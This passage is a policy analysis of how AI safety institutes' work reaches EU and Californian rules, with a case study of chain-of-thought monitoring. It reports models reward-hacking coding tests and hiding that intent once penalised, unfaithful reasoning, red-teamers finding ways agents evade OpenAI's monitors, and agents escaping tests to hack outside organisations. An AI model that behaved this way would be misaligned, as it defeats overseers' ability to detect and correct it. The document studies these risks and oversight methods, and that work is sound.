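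The American office had published little guidance on alignment, so the charge that it abandoned the subject needs qualifying. In January 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it was drafting a guideline on misuse. A focus on security does not have to exclude alignment research. The British institute, AISI, dropped "safety" from its name that February and opened the Alignment Project five months later, and it had the money and staff to work on both security and alignment.

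The promised guidelines on agent security are the centre's best opportunity to bring the two together. They could recommend that companies monitor their agents and report how many planted attacks the monitor misses. This advice would fit the centre's security mandate, and a purchaser such as GSA could copy it into a contract.

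## What binding rules take from these bodies

A federal purchaser can make NIST guidance binding on one supplier, but legislators and regulators can bind a whole industry. By December 2026, developers of the most capable models faced two main sets of rules: the EU's AI Act, together with the Code, and a group of American state laws led by California's SB 53.

Binding rules can use an intermediary's work in three ways. They can cite it in a preamble, which helps explain the law but binds nobody. They can require developers to consider guidance, which means reading it and explaining what they did in response. Or they can require developers to use a particular method, and a regulator can check whether they did. If the online shop only had to consider AISI's advice on AI reviewers, the engineer might still approve her 14,000 lines of refund code on trust. She would at least know how many faults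 to expect if the law required a reviewer with a tested error rate.

### How signing the Code relates to the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the European market. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the detail with ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

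Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Meta declined in July 2025. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Only following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance.

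Standards could therefore matter more to the institutes than the Code does. One of the Code's recitals recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that institutes were well placed to help write such standards because they combine technical expertise with government status. It compared three groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, an arrangement that included China, and a globally inclusive one. A test method from AISI could reach European developers through an international standard, even if no European rule mentioned AISI.

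### The one mention of the institutes

The chapter names the institutes once. When signatories list the risks a model could pose, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from its panel of scientific experts. They must do the same for "other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", but only if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose.

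This duty covers only the identification of risks. If an endorsed Network warned that coding agents were learning to hide faults, signatories would have to consider the warning when they drew up their lists of risks, but they would not have to try even a good method it published for catching those faults. The Network's recent work is also a poor match for the clause, because *Best Practice* advises evaluators on running tests and does not cover how likely a model is to misbehave.

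The International AI Safety Report would fit better because it mainly describes risks, but the drafters did not name it, even though Bengio chaired one of the working groups. A signatory might still read it, since companies must gather general information about each risk. The drafters suggest methods such as literature reviews and expert interviews, and each company chooses which literature to review.

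AISI may benefit more from a clause that doesn't mention institutes. It requires signatories to describe whether outside actors, including governments, have any influence on decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process. They must also state whether such input informed the decision on a particular model. Suppose AISI tested a model and privately advised its developer to wait. The developer could release it anyway, but it could not truthfully tell the AI Office that it had received no outside input. At present, regulators usually have no record of AISI's private advice.

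Signatories must explain how far their security measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the drafters named as an example a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. An appendix lists controls, including multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who has access. A company may replace a listed control only with one that achieves the same aim. Security engineers had used most of these controls for years before anyone applied them to AI. The chapter has no comparable list for supervising a model's work.

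### Stricter rules for tests than for safeguards

Two glossary definitions in the Code determine how easily research can enter its requirements. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology.

The first definition makes it harder for an institute to lead developers. AISI can publish a statement on technical best practice, as it did in October 2026, but its recommendations count as best practice under the Code only when developers accept them. The second definition is more favorable, because researchers can advance the forefront without the industry's agreement.

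Signatories have to meet the state of the art when they evaluate models, estimate and model risks, and measure how well safeguards work. The operative clause requires only that the safeguards they choose be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attack. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art. A researcher who had shown that debate beat every other method could use that recital to argue that companies should adopt debate, but a company could reply that the clause lets it choose.

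The clause gives eight examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of a model
- changing its behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse some requests
- releasing it in stages
- giving other people tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about its behaviour
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safe
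- emerging methods, such as transparency into a model's written reasoning and defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards

The list does not include debate or weak-to-strong generalisation. Debate could fit under quantitative guarantees if the theory ever held for real models, and AI control fits fairly well under emerging methods. But the eight items listed are only examples, so a signatory could leave any of them out and still comply.

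The appendix on evaluations is much closer to the institutes' work. Tests have to be accurate in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The drafters suggest using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and inspecting in detail what an agent did. The Network's *Best Practice* makes similar recommendations. It appeared in July 2026, a year after the Code, so it can't have been the source, but it may still help signatories. They can use technical evaluation standards and publicly available tools to show that a result is reproducible, and NIST's AI 800-2 or AISI's Inspect software would be natural choices.

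Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search properly and find nobody suitable. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A national institute could qualify, but no clause reserves the work for one. Evaluators are entitled to adequate time, and the drafters regard 20 business days as enough for most tests. AISI has no comparable entitlement in Britain.

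### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list a model's ability to evade human oversight and the degree of human oversight among the possible sources of danger. European rules therefore cover the problem that oversight researchers study.

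The chapter comes closest to their methods in its rules for the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before they release a model. The report must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under this clause, a company whose model reviews code written by other models must disclose that use, but not how many faults the model misses.

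Another clause might bring out that figure. It requires signatories to test each safeguard in proportion to how much their case for safety depends on it, and to consider whether anyone could get around it. For example, a developer might accept the risk of sabotage by its coding agents because an AI reviewer checks everything they write. The developer would then have to test the reviewer against agents trying to slip faults past it, and describe the reviewer's limitations in its Model Report. The clause does not specify an acceptable miss rate or a standard set of faults, so two companies could follow it and produce figures that can't be compared.

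The Model Report must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to a safety case, although the drafters don't use the term. A developer could submit an argument modelled on AISI's debate sketch, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the gaps that Buhl and colleagues identified remained.

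The Code mostly uses "oversight" in a different sense from oversight research. One commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for "systemic risk oversight", by which the drafters mean a board or committee supervising the company's risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to explain how to interpret this commitment and who should hold which responsibility, and adds a detailed checklist. Board members have no similar checklist for judging whether their company's AI reviewer can be trusted.

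### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

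The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

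Some of those questions concern the bodies between research and government. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how much access companies give outside evaluators and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. She did not name the companies. A developer that had received advice from AISI or CAISI might have to explain what it did with that advice, and could be fined if it kept refusing to answer. The Commission is using a fairly obscure reporting clause to ask these questions, but it still cannot penalise a company merely for rejecting the advice.

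The Commission has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The staff can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a new scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen had meanwhile called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

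The size of its staff affects which clauses the Commission can realistically enforce. An inspector can quickly confirm that a company uses multi-factor authentication, but judging a company's argument that its AI reviewer is reliable takes specialists, and each company's argument will be different. Institutes could make this easier by agreeing on a test for AI reviewers, which the AI Office could then ask every company to run.

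The first hard case is an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their tests and hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers such escapes. Signatories of the Code have agreed to assess risks during development as well as after release, but the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it can't extend what the Act covers. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the Commission would have little power over the development stage, when AI agents do much of their least supervised work.

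### A framework that the developer writes itself

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own rules instead of a common code. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company's published framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, from setting danger thresholds to securing model weights.

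The first subject is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute only requires a company to describe its approach to incorporating standards, so a company that described a minimal approach would arguably comply. Brookings overstates this as a requirement that frameworks show alignment with national and international standards.

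Guidance from an institute could still become enforceable through this clause. Suppose NIST finishes AI 800-2, its guideline on automated tests, and a developer writes in its framework that it will follow the guideline for all its capability evaluations. The law requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the guideline would become binding even though the legislature never chose it. If the developer then tested a model another way, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

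The same penalty gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise to catch 99% of planted faults is much easier to break than a statement like "we consider relevant NIST guidance." A developer can also remove a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

It's also unclear which institute documents the clause covers. The law doesn't define a national standard, and NIST's guidelines are voluntary, with some still in draft. AISI's October statement is neither a standard nor, so far, an industry consensus. A developer could still cite it, since companies can go further than the law requires.

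The tenth subject comes closest to oversight research. Developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law therefore covers AI agents working inside a company, where AISI has usually needed an invitation. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so the duty doesn't cover smaller failures such as faulty refunds at an online shop. The law also lets the company choose its method, so it could meet this duty with debate, a human reviewer or a simple filter.

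Two other clauses refer to outside work. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least about as strict as California's own rules. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but once it does, failing to comply breaks Californian law. A CAISI guideline could become binding this way, but only for incident reporting. California's Department of Technology must also review each year whether the law's definitions still match the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The International AI Safety Report would be an obvious source for that review, but the review concerns which models and companies the law covers, not how those companies should supervise their systems.

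The legislature's findings, in the preamble, cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and the working group that the governor set up to write it. This is an expert report, but it did not come from an AI safety institute.

### The first year in California

SB 53 follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what they claim. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the approach a year after the law passed. They called the law a critical first step and found that several risks that were hypothetical when it passed had since been documented, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

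A year on, Singer and colleagues still treated how detailed the frameworks should be as California's choice. That choice largely determines how useful the clause on standards is. If the state accepts one sentence, developers may only mention institute guidance. If it expects them to name each standard, describe where they use it and explain where they don't, outsiders could compare companies and ask why one of them had ignored a well-supported method. Singer and colleagues also concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

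Some policy experts explain the purpose of SB 53 in terms of the "evidence dilemma", the Report's central theme. They present the law as a way out of the dilemma because it produces evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. The statute does not use the term. So far, the Report has had more influence on how policy experts explain the law than on what developers have to do.

### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

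New York's RAISE Act follows California's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like California, New York relies on frameworks that developers write, so institute guidance enters them mainly when a company chooses to adopt it. Singer and colleagues also list Illinois among the states that SB 53 has inspired.

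The federal government could override all of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a single national framework. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in November 2026 Singer and colleagues were still writing about how California should implement SB 53. The California legislature anticipated the conflict and wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

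SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agreement between CAISI and a developer counts as such a contract and requires the developer to keep certain test results secret, the developer might not have to disclose them in California, which could leave the state with less information.

Preemption might not reduce the influence of research on rules. If Congress wrote a national law, it would probably turn to NIST or CAISI for technical detail, and it could require developers to follow what those bodies publish, which no state has done. But CAISI has published little about supervising AI systems, so a law that relied heavily on its work would contain little on the subject.

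### What developers cite in their own frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks suggest which outside documents they find useful. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed guidance on protecting model weights, including RAND's report, advice on secure deployment from the US National Security Agency and its partners, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels to express how well the company should protect its models.

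All of these citations concern security against theft and intrusion, and none of the cited documents came from an AI safety institute. NIST first published its catalogue long before CAISI existed. The companies relied on outside guidance for security, which is also the subject on which the Code names a document, probably in both cases because security guidance is detailed enough to follow.

Institute documents may appear more often in what companies send to the AI Office. Signatories must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, which could include a national institute. The AI Office sees the full framework and Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Californian frameworks are public, so changes in what companies cite are easier to track there.

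### Where each example belongs

| Kind of uptake | Where it appears | What it refers to | Does it reach oversight methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in a preamble | SB 53, findings | California Report on Frontier AI Policy | No |
| Citation in a preamble | The Code, recitals | International standards in general | Only if a standard covers them |
| Duty to consider guidance | The Code, listing risks | The Network, if the AI Office endorses it | No |
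| Duty to consider guidance | The Code, decisions to proceed | Advice from outside actors, including governments | Only if the advice concerns oversight |
| Duty to consider guidance | The Code, security | RAND's report | No |
| Duty to consider guidance | SB 53, with a similar design in New York | Standards and industry best practices | Only if the developer adopts one that does |
| Duty to consider guidance | SB 53, yearly review by the state | Scientific literature and standards | No |
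| Duty to use a method | The Code, security | Listed controls or equivalents | No |
| Duty to use a method | The Code, testing safeguards | State-of-the-art tests, with no institute named | Partly: a company that relies on an AI reviewer must test it |
| Duty to use a method | SB 53, incident reports | Federal guidance that the state designates and a developer chooses | No |

No rule in the table requires a developer to use debate, weak-to-strong generalisation or any other scalable oversight method. A rule that draws on an institute's work does so through a duty to consider guidance, and the one clause that names the institutes is about listing risks.

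The talk published by FAR.AI praises the Code for setting goals and leaving room for new ways to reach them. This flexibility can be defended because a company that finds a better method can adopt it immediately under the Code. A recital also recognises safer or more efficient alternatives as worth considering for wider use.

But rules about outcomes work only if somebody can measure the outcome. A regulator can limit a car's emissions without specifying how the engine should work, because it can put the car on a test bench. No equivalent test exists for an AI reviewer, particularly one that checks work no person could check. The Code already obliges signatories to test the safeguards they rely on, so the institutes' oversight research would probably have more effect on binding rules if it produced an agreed test for AI reviewers than if it produced another recommended method.

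## A method that has travelled further: monitoring a model's written reasoning

The safety chapter of the EU's Code mentions chains of thought seven times and never mentions debate, although chain-of-thought monitoring is a much newer method. OpenAI published the best-known experiment on it in March 2025, seven years after the first paper on debate and four months before the Code.

### Catching a model that writes "Let's hack"

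In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model as it was trained to program, with a reward when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to pass without writing working code: it could make the program quit before any test ran while signalling success, or make the testing software skip the tests. It often wrote down the plan in its reasoning first, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

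Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to detect the cheating. It caught 60% of cases when given only the agent's actions, and 95% when also given the agent's reasoning.

A monitor this good would save the engineer at the online shop a lot of reading. Suppose her coding agents finish 10,000 tasks in a month and cheat on 50. The monitor would flag 47 or 48 of the cheats and miss the other two or three. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the honest tasks, she would have about 147 tasks to review instead of 10,000.

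Baker and colleagues then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor detected it planning to cheat. A little of this training made the model both more honest and more capable. With more, however, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor detected little. A company can therefore make the monitor ineffective by training on what it reveals. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers may have to avoid training on the reasoning and accept a somewhat worse model, a trade-off they called the "monitorability tax".

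Written reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. A monitor looking for models that use leaked answers would have missed most of these cases.

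### Why difficult work leaves a written trace

Most current models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Information can return from a late layer to an early one only through the words the model has written. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

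*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) used this to separate tasks where a model must write down its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, which may be why models so often didn't mention the hints. Planning a long act of sabotage while avoiding detection probably takes working memory, so a monitor should have a better chance where the potential harm is greater. But a model might still write only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest silently. The paper also left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

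They described the opportunity as fragile, because developers could lose it in several ways:

- More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Training the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could make it a less faithful record.
- Training only the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning too, because the same parts of the model produce both.
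- New architectures could let models reason in streams of numbers instead of words.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of how monitorable a model is, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. If readability fell during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. They accepted that a company might give up a little readability for a large gain in alignment. They did not recommend showing the reasoning to users, because embarrassing passages would tempt companies to train models to make their reasoning look safe.

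A company could act on these requests at its next product launch, whereas AISI's debate sketch had mostly left researchers a list of problems to solve.

### What the intermediaries kept

The Report included the method within months. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) list five places where a developer can monitor an AI system: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, its chain of thought and its outputs. Their 19-word description of chain-of-thought monitors cites only references marked with the asterisk for industry work. They warn that a model given feedback on its reasoning may hide suspicious steps and still produce bad results.

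The warning conveys Baker's main finding in half a sentence. It leaves out the detection rates and the benefit of light training, but an official who read it would know what the method does and how a developer could spoil it. The same writers gave no comparable description of debate.

The Singapore Consensus of 2026 lists reading models' reasoning among "conventional" monitoring techniques, alongside content filters. It places debate in a separate part on controlling highly capable systems. In the technical chapter, the contributors warn that training pressure on the reasoning can make it "actively misleading". The page for policymakers omits this warning and recommends only research on keeping chains of thought honest and readable.

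This omission could do harm. If a government read the policy page and required that a model's reasoning contain no deceptive statements, the easiest way for a company to comply would be to penalise such statements in training. Baker's experiment suggests that the statements would then disappear, but some of the deception would remain and the monitor would stop finding it.

AISI used the method when it investigated the attack by Mythos 5. The US centre's closest contribution is its joint paper with AISI on analysing logs. The Network refers evaluators to that paper.

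### How much the Code requires

Samwald and colleagues mention reasoning twice in their list of eight example safeguards. One safeguard is removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning. The last item on the list is "other emerging safety mitigations, such as for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning".

That phrase requires nothing by itself, because the list only gives examples. "Transparency" is also vague. It could mean letting staff read the reasoning, showing it to customers, or studying whether it reflects what the model computes. A company could let staff read the reasoning without studying whether it reflects what the model computes, and so trust a record that was mostly false.

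A clause on monitoring after release is much stronger. Signatories "will provide" enough independent evaluators with free access to a model's chains of thought, including those of the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. It is exempt from giving access only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Some companies hide the full reasoning from customers, so evaluators may see text that customers cannot.

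The duty covers chains of thought only "if available". A developer that switched to a model with no written reasoning would have none to share, and the Code does not forbid the switch. The developer would probably have to report it, though, because each Model Report must explain material changes that affect how well companies can manage risk, and one of the drafters' examples is a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

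The drafters may also have had something like Baker's result in mind when they required signatories to describe the limitations of their safeguards. The limitation they give as an example is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later ones harder to identify.

| Where | What it keeps about the method | Warning about training on the reasoning | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
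| Position paper, July 2025 | How it works, how it could fail and what to measure | In full | Nothing, though it makes three requests |
| The Code, July 2025 | An example of an "emerging" safeguard | Indirect, through the duty to describe limitations | Give outside evaluators access to reasoning where it exists |
| The Report's update, November 2025 | One of five places to monitor | Half a sentence | Nothing |
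| Singapore Consensus, technical chapter, 2026 | Reasoning may not reflect how a model decided | Clear | Nothing |
| Singapore Consensus, policy page, 2026 | Research should keep reasoning honest and readable | None | Nothing |

### What developers do with it

Google DeepMind soon responded to the first of the three requests, which was for standard tests. Its *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that any capable model can use to grade another model's reasoning. The grader scores legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Frontier models scored well, but a high score doesn't show that a model couldn't hide its reasoning if it tried, so developers still need stress tests.

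OpenAI has described the fullest system in public. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers that come before any human response: probes examine the model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent does, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. The company also addresses how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide, the danger Baker and colleagues had identified. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and internal use among the company's ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

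Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested this system for three weeks with deep access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. While those runs were unmonitored, the system could not catch anything in them, however well it read a model's reasoning. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

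OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become less useful. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, tracked two warning signs. One is how much a model can work out without writing anything down, since a model that can do more silently has less need to reveal its reasoning. The other is how well it can control what it writes, which could help it hide something. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes.

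Both measures are imperfect, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. They also call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so the company is relying on a source of evidence that its own researchers expect to weaken.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had concluded a year earlier that a robust safety case built on written reasoning would need significant technical advances. A developer would have to show that its model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. The developer might also have to change its training methods so that the reasoning stays readable, or train a second model to translate reasoning that people could no longer follow.

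### Why this method and not debate

Monitoring a model's written reasoning takes little extra work, whereas debate needs a new training process. Bengio and colleagues explain in the Report's 2026 edition that developers let models write out intermediate steps because this improves their performance, especially in mathematics, programming and science. The text therefore exists whether or not anybody monitors it, and the monitor can be an ordinary model with a prompt.

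Cost can't be the whole explanation, because weak-to-strong generalisation is also fairly cheap to try. It takes a weaker model's labels and an ordinary training run, yet neither the Code nor the Report's passages on oversight mention it. Monitoring could also become a greater burden if developers had to give up a more capable architecture to keep the reasoning readable.

Developers were also using the method early. Baker and colleagues tested their monitor on a frontier model in training, and OpenAI later extended monitoring to all staff use of its frontier models. Officials can describe an existing practice without first deciding whether it is possible, and they can study incidents. Early use explains the attention from AISI and the Singapore Consensus better than it explains the Code, whose drafters still called such methods "emerging" in July 2025. The effect of early use is also hard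 to separate from that of low cost, since companies probably started early because monitoring was cheap.

Officials can also quickly grasp the idea of reading what a model wrote before it acted. It requires no complexity theory, and a line such as "Let's hack" is easy to quote in a briefing. This simplicity may have helped the method onto the Singapore Consensus's policy page, where each topic gets only a phrase or two. But the same page includes tamper-resistant unlearning, which aims to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model and is no easier to explain than debate. The simplicity can also mislead officials into taking the text for a complete record of the model's thinking, which Anthropic's experiment with hints showed it often isn't.

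The remaining explanation is that AI companies backed the method before any institute did. OpenAI published its experiment four months before the position paper. 22 of the paper's 41 authors, including all three senior authors, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though everyone signed as an individual. By the time the Report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus described the method, prominent researchers at all three companies had publicly recommended it. This suggests that intermediaries mostly confirm what developers already do, and that debate has stalled because no developer is known to use the method in production.

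Several facts count against that reading. Korbak was at AISI when he became joint first author of the position paper, and five AISI colleagues also signed it, so AISI staff helped make the case for the method at the same time as most of the company researchers. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation were also introduced by company staff, at OpenAI, so starting in a company doesn't distinguish monitoring from the other methods.

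The Code provides better evidence that a public process can add something. Samwald and colleagues required signatories to open their models' reasoning to outside evaluators. The position paper, published five days later, did not include this request. Some of the Code's wording may also have spread. At least one company's safety framework from November 2025 lists training-data filtering, staged access and chain-of-thought transparency together, in the same order as the Code. The company may have changed only its paperwork, but it probably took the list from the drafters rather than from a laboratory's research. However, the drafters worked on rules for the EU, so their success is little evidence of what AISI or CAISI can achieve through advice.

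In December 2026, AISI warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published a similar conclusion three weeks earlier, so the warning is weaker evidence of independent influence.

Monitoring written reasoning has therefore spread further than debate mostly because it came into use early and required little sacrifice. Support from the companies' own researchers also made it easier for public bodies to adopt. So far, developers have given up little to keep their models' reasoning readable. The intermediaries' influence would be tested more if a company found that a model was faster, cheaper and more capable when it didn't write out its reasoning. AISI could advise against releasing the model and the Singapore Consensus could call for more research, but under the Code the company could still release it if it judged the remaining risk acceptable and explained the change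 to the AI Office.

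## Shared people, shared money and independence

AISI staff and company researchers co-wrote the position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, and the documents that officials read also share authors. An official who finds the same advice in two of these documents may therefore wonder whether two groups of experts reached it independently.

### Who worked on what

The table compares the Report's 2026 edition, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the EU's Code, and the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's SB 53. It leaves out people who only reviewed a draft.

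| Person | The Report | Singapore Consensus | The Code | Carnegie report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Steering committee | Working group chair | – |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer | Contributor | – | Writing group |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Lead writer | – | – |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser to the chair, then consultant | Lead writer | – | – |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group | Writing coordinator, secretariat | – | – |
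| Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray | Chapter leads | Contributors | – | – |
| Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior advisers | Steering committee | – | – |
| Jonathan Barry | Secretariat | Contributor | – | – |
| Daniel Privitera | Special adviser to the chair, then consultant | – | Vice-chair | – |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | – | Working group chair | – |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writing group | – | Vice-chair | – |
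| Scott Singer | Writing group | – | – | Lead writer |
| Dawn Song | – | Steering committee | – | Advisory group |
| Marta Ziosi | – | – | Vice-chair | Writing group |

Nobody worked on all four, though Bengio and Clare each worked on three. The overlap between the Report and the Consensus is greatest among the people in charge. Bengio and colleagues credit six people with leading the writing of the Report, and four of them also contributed to the Consensus, compared with only two of the other 28 writers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues name three lead writers for the Consensus. Two of them had worked on the Report, as had four of the 14 members of the steering committee.

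GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, had people on all four: a writer for the Report, a contributor to the Consensus, a vice-chair of the Code and two of the Carnegie report's authors. It also has close ties to AISI and the companies. Jade Leung, who helped to found GovAI and had worked at OpenAI, was AISI's chief technology officer in late 2025, according to GovAI. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to Google DeepMind.

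### How people carry ideas

The "evidence dilemma" shows how authors can carry an idea from one text to another. Bengio and colleagues warned of "entrenching ineffective interventions", and Singer and colleagues warn of "entrenching ineffective policies". The wording is probably similar because Singer and Clare worked on both texts.

Two of the International AI Safety Report's writers, Singer and Bommasani, also led the writing of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the legislature cites in the preamble to SB 53. The statute does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

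Several people who worked on the Carnegie report had changed jobs by the time it came out. Michael Chen had gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, had joined OpenAI. Clare and another author had moved to Coefficient Giving, which funds Resolution.

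Chen's move shows how a small field can help government. An official who has spent months working out how detailed a safety framework should be will notice when a company submits a vague one. But a company that hires someone with the same knowledge can also use it to work out the minimum detail it needs to provide.

### AISI's place in the Report's secretariat

AISI supplies nine of the 14 people in the Report's secretariat. The other five come from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. AISI therefore helps run an assessment of a field in which it also funds and publishes research. A secretariat can influence a report without writing any of it, for example by suggesting reviewers or deciding how long they have to comment.

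But the 2026 edition covers debate only briefly and does no more than cite AISI's debate sketch, although debate is a speciality of AISI's alignment team. This suggests that AISI did not use its position to promote its own research.

### Company money and the LawZero grant

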